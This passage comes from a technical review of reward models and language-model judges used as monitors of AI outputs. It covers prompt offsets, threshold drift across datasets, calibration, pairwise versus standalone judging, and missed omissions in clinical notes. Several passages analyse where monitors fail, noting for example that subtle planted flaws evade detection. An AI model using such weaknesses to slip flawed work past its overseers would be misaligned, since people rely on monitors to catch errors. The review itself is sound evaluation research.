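Only part of that difference comes from the missing scale. The Bradley–Terry model was trained only on which answer people preferred, while the regression model was trained on how highly they rated each one. A regression model trained on just the rating gaps, without prompt averages, came within 0.060 points of the full version. That smaller figure is the better estimate of what the averages contributed in this experiment.

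### Are the offsets noise?

If offsets are unconstrained, it seems sensible to remove them by estimating how highly a reward model tends to score answers to a given prompt and subtracting that amount from each score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for six published reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they had two small language models write twelve reference answers, averaged each reward model's scores for these, and subtracted the average from its scores for the four human-rated answers. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged.

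The selections got worse for all six models. The average rating of the top 30% started between 3.20 and 3.33 and fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest loss, 0.33 points, because the subtraction replaced half of its 454 selected answers with answers rated 0.66 points lower on average (2.65 instead of 3.31).

The losses also appeared outside HelpSteer. On news summaries, five of the six models selected summaries that covered less of the important content, though the interval for one of the five included zero. On a test of instruction-following, the share of selected answers that met all the instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. Two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points on HelpSteer when the researchers subtracted prompt averages from their ratings.

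So the offsets contain useful information, even in models trained only on comparisons. Using their raw scores, the three models in the group that learned from comparisons selected sets averaging 3.20 to 3.27, not far below the 3.28 to 3.33 of the three that learned from ratings. This is probably because the features that make one answer better than another to the same prompt, such as getting the facts right or addressing the question, also distinguish good answers from bad ones across prompts, so a network that learns to reward them within prompts tends to reward them across prompts too. The loss permits useless offsets, but training doesn't usually produce them.

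Much of the variation in the offsets is also unrelated to quality. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for 34 to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores, but for essentially none of the variance in human ratings. These differences are the item effects that made matched-pair accuracy differ from AUC in the earlier model. One source is prompt length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts at the median length and found that all 17 released models they checked scored answers to the longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the two halves barely differed. A monitor built on such a model would flag answers to long prompts too often.

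Subtracting the prompt average removes its useful part along with its useless part. The researchers also tried to keep the useful part by giving separate weights to the prompt average and to each answer's distance from it. They fitted these weights on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. The resulting selections differed from those based on raw scores by between −0.011 and +0.018 points, with no clear improvement for any model.

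Comparing answers correctly across prompts would improve selection much more than ranking them better within each prompt. Keeping each model's ranking of the four answers to every prompt, but using the human ratings to decide how many answers to take from each, would raise the average rating of the selected answers by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only another 0.04 to 0.06. These figures are upper limits because HelpSteer has only one rater per answer, and selecting answers by those ratings also exploits the rater's mistakes. Even so, a benchmark that tests only rankings within prompts misses most of the possible gain.

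Pair tests must exclude prompts whose answers are all equally good or bad, but those prompts matter when answers are pooled. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scoring models by the quality of the set each one selected instead of by its accuracy within prompts, and the chosen models did 0.040 points better on new prompts. Dropping the 57 prompts whose four answers had identical ratings eliminated this advantage.

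### Does a threshold carry over to new data?

Keeping the top 30% of a pool sets a new threshold for each pool, but a monitor usually has to use a threshold chosen earlier on other data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the score that 30% of answers passed on one half of the HelpSteer prompts, then applied it to the other half and to HelpSteer2. Between 26 and 35% of answers passed on the other half, and between 46 and 60% passed on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The table gives both results from repeating the test with the halves swapped, and the loss from subtracting prompt averages.

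| Reward model | Trained on | Passing on HelpSteer2 | Change after subtracting prompt averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | comparisons | 46.0%, 48.8% | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | comparisons | 32.6%, 32.2% | −0.264 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | comparisons | 49.1%, 49.5% | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 53.5%, 57.3% | −0.128 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 57.5%, 60.4% | −0.150 |
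| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 54.4%, 57.0% | −0.066 |

The three models trained on ratings moved furthest from 30%, although their training loss penalises prompt offsets. An anchored loss therefore doesn't guarantee a stable threshold. Regression ties the scores to the ratings in the training data, but the scores can still drift on prompts and responses unlike those in that data.

Some of the change may be justified, since more answers should pass if those in HelpSteer2 are better. We can't tell from the ratings whether they are, because the two datasets differ in where the answers came from, who rated them and how. For four of the six models, the share of passing answers rated below 2 stayed within five percentage points of its original value, which suggests that many of the extra passing answers were acceptable.

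Either way, a team with a fixed number of reviewers has a problem. A filter that used to hold back 70% of answers would now hold back only 40 to 54%. The relative change can be larger at the strict thresholds that monitors use. If scores are normally distributed, a change from 30% to 50% passing is a shift of about half a standard deviation. A shift of the same size toward more alarms would raise a false alarm rate of 1% to 3.6%.

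These experiments measured the helpfulness of ordinary chat answers, not misbehaviour, and they selected the best 10 to 70% of responses, whereas a monitor looks for the worst 1% or so. For five of the six models, subtracting each prompt's average score hurt selection most at the strictest setting, 10%, which suggests that these averages matter more as the selection narrows. But they may not help a monitor detect deliberately planted flaws, because information about the prompt, such as the topic of a code change, can mislead it.

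### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papers describe reward models as calibrated in two senses, and only one of them concerns a common scale.

In the first sense, the model's preference probabilities match how often people make each choice, so people should prefer the first answer in about 80% of the pairs where the model gives it an 80% chance of winning. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this property on the Bradley–Terry models in the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, where each prompt has four candidate answers, one of them correct. It converted each model's four scores into probabilities that each answer was the best, sorted these probabilities into ten bands, and compared the average probability in each band with how often those answers were correct. Models with lower calibration error also tended to be more accurate. This correlation was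 strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

A model can pass this test with any prompt offsets. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items, the probability that an answer is best equals e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four answers. Adding *c* to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by eᶜ, so the probability stays the same. In the example with four scores, the good answer has an 88% chance of beating the bad one under both prompts, before and after the shift. If people choose the good answer 88% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated in this sense, even when no single threshold separates good answers from bad ones across prompts.

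In the second sense, responses with the same standalone score are about equally good, whatever their prompts. A model can have this property without the first. If someone multiplies all its scores by ten, the order of responses across prompts stays the same, and the threshold only has to be multiplied by ten too. But the model's preference probabilities become far too extreme, since a lead of 2 points becomes a lead of 20 and the probability rises from 88% to almost 100%. Neither sense makes the score a calibrated probability that a response is bad.

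Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, tested both senses on the same model. For the first, they converted the score gap between two answers into a confidence, fitting the conversion on half of a benchmark's pairs and testing it on the other half. Their model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM. In the second test, the only one relevant to flagging responses one at a time, they scored 948 single responses to different prompts and measured how well the scores separated responses that users liked from ones they disliked.

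### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons between answers to different prompts. The difference in scores then includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the shifts no longer cancel. Suppose a labeller says the good answer to prompt A is better than the bad answer to prompt B. With the original scores of 3 and 0.5, the loss on this comparison is 0.08. After the shift, the scores are 3 and 3.5, and the loss rises to 0.97. If enough comparisons link the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset remains free, as in Chatbot Arena.

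Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt and make a theoretical case for comparing across prompts. But they aim to order responses more accurately for training language models, not to find a threshold that holds on new data. Comparisons across prompts are also harder for labellers, who have to decide whether a decent poem is better than a slightly wrong tax calculation. The question is easier to define for a monitor, since a reviewer can reasonably say which of two unrelated code changes is more likely to contain a serious flaw.

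A second approach combines comparisons with ratings. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two outputs, one trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs and the other trained to predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Joint training made the reward model harder for a language model to exploit during optimisation on unfamiliar prompts, and it let a 7-billion-parameter model outscore a 70-billion-parameter baseline. Both results concern the quality of the reward as a training signal. Adding the same offset to every score for a prompt still leaves the comparison loss unchanged, although the shared network may limit these offsets indirectly.

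Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on labels for single responses instead of preference pairs. They took real conversations between users and chatbots and had a language model classify each user's next message as a sign of rejection, correction, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. This gave them 186,000 responses, each labeled from 1 to 4. They trained WildReward by ordinal regression, which uses the order of the labels without assuming equal distances between them. WildReward estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is 1 plus their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Because each label belongs to a single response, shifting all the scores for one prompt increases the loss.

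In the test on 948 single responses, WildReward had a higher AUC than the conventional reward models trained on preference pairs. But that comparison favours WildReward, because the test labels came from the same kind of user feedback, sorted by the same procedure, as its training data, while the other models had learned a different notion of quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide a more neutral test. On HelpSteer, the 30% of answers that WildReward scored highest had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six ordinary reward models, so its better AUC on user feedback didn't lead to better selection by rated helpfulness. On RewardBench, which tests pairs, WildReward's larger version scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight models compared, though it beat all of them on the hardest part of another benchmark, where style and length can mislead a judge.

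*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the preference pairs but changes the form of the score. The model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. The fixed range limits how far scores can shift, but it doesn't by itself give them a common meaning. If the model puts all its probability on 6 for the chosen response and on 4 for the rejected one, moving these ratings to 8 and 6 wouldn't change the loss. Training also pushes the chosen response towards 9 even if both responses are poor.

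The paper therefore adds a second kind of label. Annotators, mostly AI models with some human correction, marked responses as good, normal or bad. Training then concentrated the model's probability on scores of 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. These labels anchor the scale as ratings do, but with only three levels, and training can still include preference pairs that lack them. On RewardBench, the researchers compared the model's confidence in the three levels with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The calibration error was 26.7% for the underlying 32-billion-parameter language model, 10.6% after training on preferences, and 5.2% after adding the quality labels.

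They also scored 100 responses that experts had picked as clearly good and 100 as clearly bad. The model trained on preferences alone generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Adding quality labels to the training moved most of the good ones to between 7 and 9 and most of the bad ones to between 1 and 3. This is direct evidence that the labels made standalone scores more meaningful, but only for the easy cases. A monitor has to place its threshold among responses that are less clearly good or bad, and the researchers didn't test whether a threshold chosen on one dataset held on another.

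On ordinary benchmarks, the quality labels raised accuracy on problems with verifiable answers by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points across four model sizes, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The researchers blame noise in the labels for the losses. Another possible reason is that anchoring a model's scores makes it worse at ranking answers to the same prompt. In the experiment with prompt averages, the model with the better-anchored scores was also slightly worse at such rankings.

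## Do language-model judges decide differently when they compare than when they score?

A language-model judge's scores often disagree with its comparisons of the same items. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected about 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers and had several models score each answer from 1 to 5, then compare the two. It counted a conflict when a model preferred the answer it had scored lower, or when it called a tie in one format but not the other. The conflict rate was 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the small Llama-3.2-3B.

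A conflict doesn't reveal which of the two verdicts is wrong. Experiments with reference labels can, and they don't all favour the same format.

### Good agreement overall, poor choices within a prompt

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena from 0 to 100. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, none of them deliberately bad, and each answer had a reference score for quality. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

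The lower figure matters if a team uses the judge to pick the best of several answers. Landesberg measured how well judges do this with recovery, which is the judge's improvement over random choice as a percentage of the improvement from always picking the best answer. GPT-5 reached 21%.

The overall correlation was higher because most of the variation lay between prompts: 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, then

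0.47 = *r* × √(0.74 × 0.81) + 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is 0.06, so the prompt averages contribute 0.41 of the 0.47, and *r* is about 0.53. Suppose the judge instead gave all four answers to a prompt the same score, equal to its average for that prompt. It would have no basis for choosing among them, but its overall correlation would be 0.53 × √0.81, or about 0.48, slightly above the original 0.47.

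Here, a respectable figure for the whole pool does not reveal how weak the judge is at choosing between answers to the same prompt. The monitoring problem is the opposite, since a monitor's poor ranking of the whole pool is hidden by high accuracy on matched pairs.

In a smaller test on 500 prompts, all five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2's correlation was 0.70 within prompts and 0.87 overall, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.23 and 0.31. The difference was smaller on mathematics problems (0.30 and 0.38), where only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts.

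### What a second item in view adds

Ties explain much of GPT-5's weakness at telling apart answers to the same prompt. It used only about 20 of the 101 available scores and gave two such answers the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg therefore had the same judge score the answers in 7,000 pairs separately and also compare them directly.

| | Standalone scores | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
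| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the standalone scores tied although one answer was better according to the reference. When the judge compared the answers side by side, it chose one in 97.9% of these cases and was right 78.5% of the time. So it could detect many differences that its scores didn't show. These percentages somewhat overstate the judge's ability, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was very easy to spot.

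Comparison did worse than standalone scoring in a stricter test, where the judge had to find the best of four answers. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% when it compared all six possible pairs and 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5's recovery was 68.6% with comparison and 79.8% with scoring. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples were small (100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5), but they show that an advantage on isolated pairs doesn't always carry over to choosing among four answers.

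A judge that almost never declares a tie will also pick winners between answers of nearly equal quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used 29 tasks with two strong answers each and repeated every judgement 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The models still picked winners, but on average 13.6% of their verdicts on a task differed from their majority verdict, and this share was above 20% for more than a quarter of the tasks. On average, it took a majority vote of 11 comparisons to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from all 50.

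Both answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left the judge little room to separate them, so the small score gaps don't prove that the answers were equally good. But repeating the vote only makes the verdict more stable, and won't correct a judge that consistently prefers an answer for a bad reason.

### Confident wording and other distractions

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily irrelevant features sway a judge. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. They told the model to keep the factual content the same, including any errors. They then checked whether the judge preferred the rewritten answer.

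Rewriting the losing answer reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared answers side by side, but in about 9% when it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The gap was similar for all three kinds of rewriting and all four judges, which were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap. Making the losing answer more assertive reversed 42.5% of its side-by-side preferences but only 7% of those based on scores.

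Ties could account for part of this difference. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference, but it would be useless. In a second dataset, all the answers followed three formatting instructions that a program could check, and one answer in each pair had an added distraction. The judges were asked to assess only the formatting, so a tie was the correct result. Standalone scores tied in 85 to 93% of pairs, while side-by-side judgements tied in only 2 to 7%, but a very coarse score would also have produced the standalone ties.

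A further test shows that the standalone scores weren't just too coarse to change. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or all of them. Both side-by-side comparison and standalone scoring usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of side-by-side comparison when that answer broke one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of standalone scoring.

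This result is compatible with Landesberg's. When a judge sees two answers together, a small difference in quality or tone can decide its verdict. In Landesberg's pairs, the extra sensitivity mostly picked up differences in quality, whereas Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which the most noticeable difference was irrelevant.

Irrelevant features such as length can also distort standalone scores. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters labeled how relevant search passages were to a query. Shortening a passage while keeping its meaning consistently lowered the labels, and lengthening passages that had received low labels tended to raise them. An effect like this changes scores across a whole stream of outputs, much as prompt length did for the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested.

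### Why pair difficulty matters

A judge's accuracy on pairs also depends on how different the two items are. In Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, side-by-side accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. This judge would be right about 69% of the time on a test with nine close pairs for every distant one, and about 91% of the time on a test with the opposite mix. Standalone results were just as sensitive to the choice of items. Adding the deliberately bad answers to the main dataset raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82.

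Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that close pairs have too much influence on the usual reliability measures, such as how often a judge's verdict survives swapping the two items, how often its preferences are circular, and how often it agrees with people on individual pairs. These measures count every pair equally, but most inconsistencies occur on close pairs, where they are least informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two items' strengths differ by 0.2, the stronger one has a 55% chance of winning, so a reversed verdict is only weak evidence of an error, whereas with a difference of 3 the chance is 95% and a reversal is strong evidence.

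Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of comparisons but differed in where their errors fell. Judges that erred mostly on distant pairs, whose items rank far apart, produced much worse overall rankings. They then tested six language models on two datasets: 200 school texts ranked by how easy they were to understand, and 200 student essays ranked by quality. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between ranking accuracy and consistency after swapping the order of each pair was 0.90 when they used only the most distant quarter of pairs, but 0.25 when they used only the closest quarter.

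The order of the texts affected Gemma-3-4B especially strongly. When the two school texts in a pair were swapped, it chose the same one only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

Reversals also happen when one option is clearly better. Yu and colleagues forced their models to choose between two passages in both orders, and the two verdicts contradicted each other in 24 to 45% of pairs. They contradicted each other in nearly a third of cases even when one passage had the highest relevance grade for the query and the other was irrelevant. When the two verdicts agreed, they were right 85 to 93% of the time.

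Errors on close pairs matter more for a monitor than for a judge ranking 200 essays, where confusing neighbours in the middle of the list does little harm. A subtle flaw produces a close pair by definition, and someone hiding a flaw will try to make it subtle. A monitor's accuracy on matched pairs is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report it separately for obvious and subtle flaws.

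### Getting finer standalone scores

If comparison helps mainly by breaking ties, finer standalone scores should provide some of the same benefit. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it prints one. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both. Instead of taking that score, we can average over all of them:

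mean score = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

where *p*(*k*) is the probability of score *k*. This gives 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, and the tie disappears.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean of a judge's output distribution with its most likely output, for four judges, in both formats and on two sets of human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers from 1 to 9 without writing out any reasoning, using the mean instead of the most likely score raised its accuracy on pairs from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

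Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. The most likely scores tied in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and the mean put about 70% of those tied pairs in the right order. For GPT-4o, the advantage of comparing over scoring fell from 5.7 points to 2.5, because accuracy on side-by-side choices rose only from 89.7% with the most likely answer to 90.5% with the full probabilities. Llama's mean standalone scores were more accurate than every form of comparison tested.

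A longer scale can help as well. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared standalone relevance scores with having the model sort a list of documents, using four models and ten public search datasets. On one dataset, GPT-4o's ranking quality (a standard measure of the top ten results, with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.645 with a two-point scale to 0.737 with an 11-point scale, close to the 0.747 it reached by sorting. With the 11-point scale, sorting was significantly better in only nine of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. But sorting was better for every model on two private collections of tax and accounting documents, usually by a small margin.

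Godfrey and colleagues also asked the models to score the documents while sorting them. Seeing other documents did not reliably make the scores more accurate. Both list methods significantly lowered the AUC in 15 of the 40 combinations, and at least one of them raised it in ten.

The *TrustJudge* method combines a 100-point scale with the mean. It reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. *TrustJudge* also reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, had a conflict rate of 59% with ordinary scores, about twice that of Llama-3.1-8B.

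Written reasoning can remove the information that the mean relies on, because a judge that has written out an argument tends to put nearly all its probability on the score the argument supports. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that a brief explanation cut the average spread of GPT-4o's standalone scores by more than half. Using the mean, Llama-3.1-8B was 72.7% accurate with an explanation and 79.3% accurate without one. These results come from older models and short explanations, so a team using a newer reasoning model should run its own comparison.

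Some models are overconfident even when they give no explanation. In a study by Yu and colleagues, models labelled passages as relevant or not relevant, and their average confidence was above 95% for both correct and incorrect labels. The mean of a model's label distribution can't separate items well if almost all the probability is on one label.

Teams without access to the probabilities can ask for a score several times and average the results. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the choice rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Taking extra scores only when the top two answers had close scores achieved most of this gain, with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

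Finer scores give a monitor more possible thresholds, which matters when it must keep false alarms rare. But averaging scores removes only random noise, not prompt offsets or systematic overrating.

### The right order with the wrong threshold

In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) set a threshold for single items under both scoring and comparison, which neither Landesberg's pair test nor the experiments on distractions did. They had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 machine-learning conference submissions by their titles and abstracts. The model rated each paper from 1 to 10 and, separately, compared papers two at a time. Huang and Zhou turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, which rise with each win and fall with each loss, and rescaled them to run from 1 to 10. They then compared the results of both methods with human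 reviewers' average scores.

The two methods ranked the papers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.68 for direct scores and 0.67 for Elo. But their results were very different when Huang and Zhou rejected every paper rated below 6. Here a weak paper is one that the human reviewers scored below 6 on average, and a false alarm is the rejection of any other paper. The counts follow from the published accuracy figures.

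| Method | Weak papers rejected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | 6 of 140 (4.3%) | 0 of 92 (0%) |
| Elo from comparisons | 93 of 140 (66.4%) | 36 of 92 (39%) |

Elo ratings and direct scores had similar ROC curves, but the same threshold put them at very different points on those curves. GPT-4o-mini gave 97% of the papers a direct score between 6 and 8, so a cutoff of 6 rejected almost none of them. Elo seems far better at catching weak papers at that cutoff, but it also rejected more than a third of the other papers.

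Huang and Zhou checked this on all 11,513 submissions with reviewer scores, 59.5% of which were weak. They set each method's threshold so that it also rejected 59.5% of papers. They measured agreement with the reviewers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa for direct scoring rose from 0.004 to 0.112, while Elo's reached 0.079. Direct scoring used three calls per paper and Elo used 12.5. On the smaller set, with equal numbers of calls, averaging five direct scores gave a kappa of 0.296, compared with 0.225 for Elo.

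So comparison appeared to do better because of where the ratings fell relative to the threshold, not because it ranked the papers better. The correction to the threshold used the true share of weak papers, which a deployed monitor would have to estimate. The correction didn't improve direct scoring's ranking, which was still poor, and even with it no method was more accurate than rejecting every paper.

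Overrating causes the same problem in search. On a scale from 0 to 3, the models that Yu and colleagues tested rated passages higher than human assessors did in 45 to 67% of cases, and lower in 5 to 12%. The average excess ranged from 0.46 to 0.90 points depending on the model and dataset, and for all four models it was larger on the 2020 queries than on the 2019 ones. A threshold moved to correct for the excess on one year's queries would therefore have been slightly wrong for the other's.

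Elo ratings avoid this kind of inflation only because each score depends on the other items in the pool. Huang and Zhou set the lowest-rated paper to 1 and the highest-rated to 10, so adding one exceptionally bad paper could raise the scores of all the others. A monitor that used Elo ratings would need a fixed set of reference items to compare with each new output, and would still need a threshold for the resulting rating.

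## Can a judge that ranks a flawed document below its clean twin also flag it alone?

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured ranking and flagging on the same documents with the same scores. The documents were clinical notes of the kind that AI scribes write from a doctor's conversation with a patient. Three published audits of such notes attribute between 54% and 86% of the errors to omissions, facts from the conversation that the note leaves out. The usual automated check is a judge that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems.

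The judges usually ranked a note with a false statement below its correct version, and they often flagged it when they saw it alone. Most of them could do neither when the note was missing a fact. Some methods ranked notes with omissions well, but the method that ranked them best was not the one that flagged them best.

### Notes with one known flaw

Fox and colleagues needed notes that were correct except for a single flaw. They couldn't use clinicians' notes from public datasets as the correct versions, because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in some important way. So they had one model list the facts in each transcript and other models check the list, then made the clean twin by repairing each note until it matched the list.

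They then made 500 flawed versions, each with one change. They removed a fact in 298 and added or altered one in 202. The main test paired 495 of the flawed versions (293 of them omissions) with 112 clean twins, so most clean twins belong to several pairs.

Facts were hard to remove completely because about a third of them appeared in more than one place in a note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed a check by two other models. The omissions therefore fall into three groups: 150 notes with no trace of the missing fact, 86 with a fragment of it, and 57 with the fact still stated elsewhere in the note.

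### Eight judges and two measures

The judge was GPT-5.4, in eight designs that combined three two-way choices. It checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It answered with pass or fail, or with a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once, or eight times with the researchers averaging the answers.

The judge saw each note separately, along with its transcript, so matched-pair accuracy here comes from comparing the standalone scores of the flawed note and its clean twin. To flag single notes, Fox and colleagues fixed a threshold for each design in advance, such as a score of 7 or below.

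| Judge design | Pairs, added or altered | Pairs, omissions | AUC, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, pass/fail, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, pass/fail, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness, pass/fail, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, pass/fail, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
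| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 0.549 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 0.573 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 0.575 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Matched-pair accuracy was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The design that ranked omissions best detected 8.3% of them and flagged 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two pass/fail designs detected over 40% of omissions but also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

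For a judge that answers pass or fail once, the result on pairs follows directly from the two rates. A pair counts as correct if the judge flags only the flawed note, and as half correct if it gives both notes the same verdict. This works out to

matched-pair accuracy = ½ + ½ × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The third design in the table gives ½ + ½ × (0.403 − 0.318), or 0.54, which matches its measured accuracy. But a judge with a detection rate of 9.5% and a false alarm rate of 1% would also score 0.54, so we can calculate the gap between the two rates from accuracy on pairs, but not either rate.

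The best design had a matched-pair accuracy of 0.634 but an AUC of only 0.575, the pattern that item effects produce. Even if correcting for those effects raised the AUC to 0.634, the judge would detect only about 21% of omissions at a 10% false alarm rate, assuming normal scores with equal spread.

The judges were much better at flagging notes with added or altered content. The simplest design, a single pass/fail verdict on support, caught 84% of them with a false alarm rate of 8.9%. The design that gave one score for both support and completeness ranked slightly more of the same pairs correctly (89.5% against 87.5%), but at its own threshold it caught only 59% of the flawed notes, with a false alarm rate of 5.7%.

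### A good ranking that still misses half the errors

Fox and colleagues also ran their best design on texts from *MEDEC* (2024), a benchmark for detecting errors in clinical notes. Physicians with no connection to the study labelled the texts. Each text contains one error or none, and each flawed text comes with a corrected version. The errors are all wrong statements, not omissions. There is no transcript, so the judge has to recognise a clinical error from the text alone.

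The sample had 156 flawed texts and 144 others with no error. The judge's matched-pair accuracy was 0.827 and its AUC was 0.811, so it distinguished flawed texts from unrelated clean ones almost as well as from their own corrected versions. But at a threshold that gave a 10% false alarm rate, it detected only 51.3% of the errors.

Nothing unusual has gone wrong here, since normal scores of equal spread with the same AUC would give a detection rate of about 49%.

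### Moving along a curve and lifting it

A new prompt can raise a judge's detection rate in two ways. It can make the judge flag all items more often, flawed or not, which moves the operating point along the same ROC curve and also raises the false alarm rate. Or it can help the judge distinguish flawed items from good ones, which raises the curve, so the judge catches more flawed items at the same false alarm rate. A team can get the first effect by changing the threshold instead of the prompt.

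Comparing judges at their default thresholds confuses the two effects. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proves that a judge that seems more sensitive can be worse. The paper measures how often a judge changes its verdict after edits that matter and after harmless ones. Suppose one judge reacts to 90% of both kinds of edit, while another reacts to 10% of the edits that matter and 5% of the harmless ones. The first seems far more sensitive. But if a different threshold would make the second react to 90% of the edits that matter and only 85% of the harmless ones, the second would be the better judge at both settings.

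Most of the changes Fox and colleagues tried mainly affected how readily the judge flagged documents, rather than how well it distinguished flawed documents from clean ones. Asking the judge to check completeness raised its detection rate for omissions in all four comparisons, but it also raised false alarms. Replacing pass/fail verdicts with scores lowered both rates. On the MEDEC texts, which contain no omissions, adding completeness to the prompt raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8% and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. With the threshold set for a 10% false alarm rate, the judge detected the same share of errors with either prompt.

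Asking eight times instead of once raised accuracy on omission pairs only from 0.585 to 0.634, using the completeness score and counting ties as half. The share of pairs in which the flawed note scored strictly lower rose more, from 27% to 43%, but this overstates the improvement because the share of ties fell from 63% to 41%.

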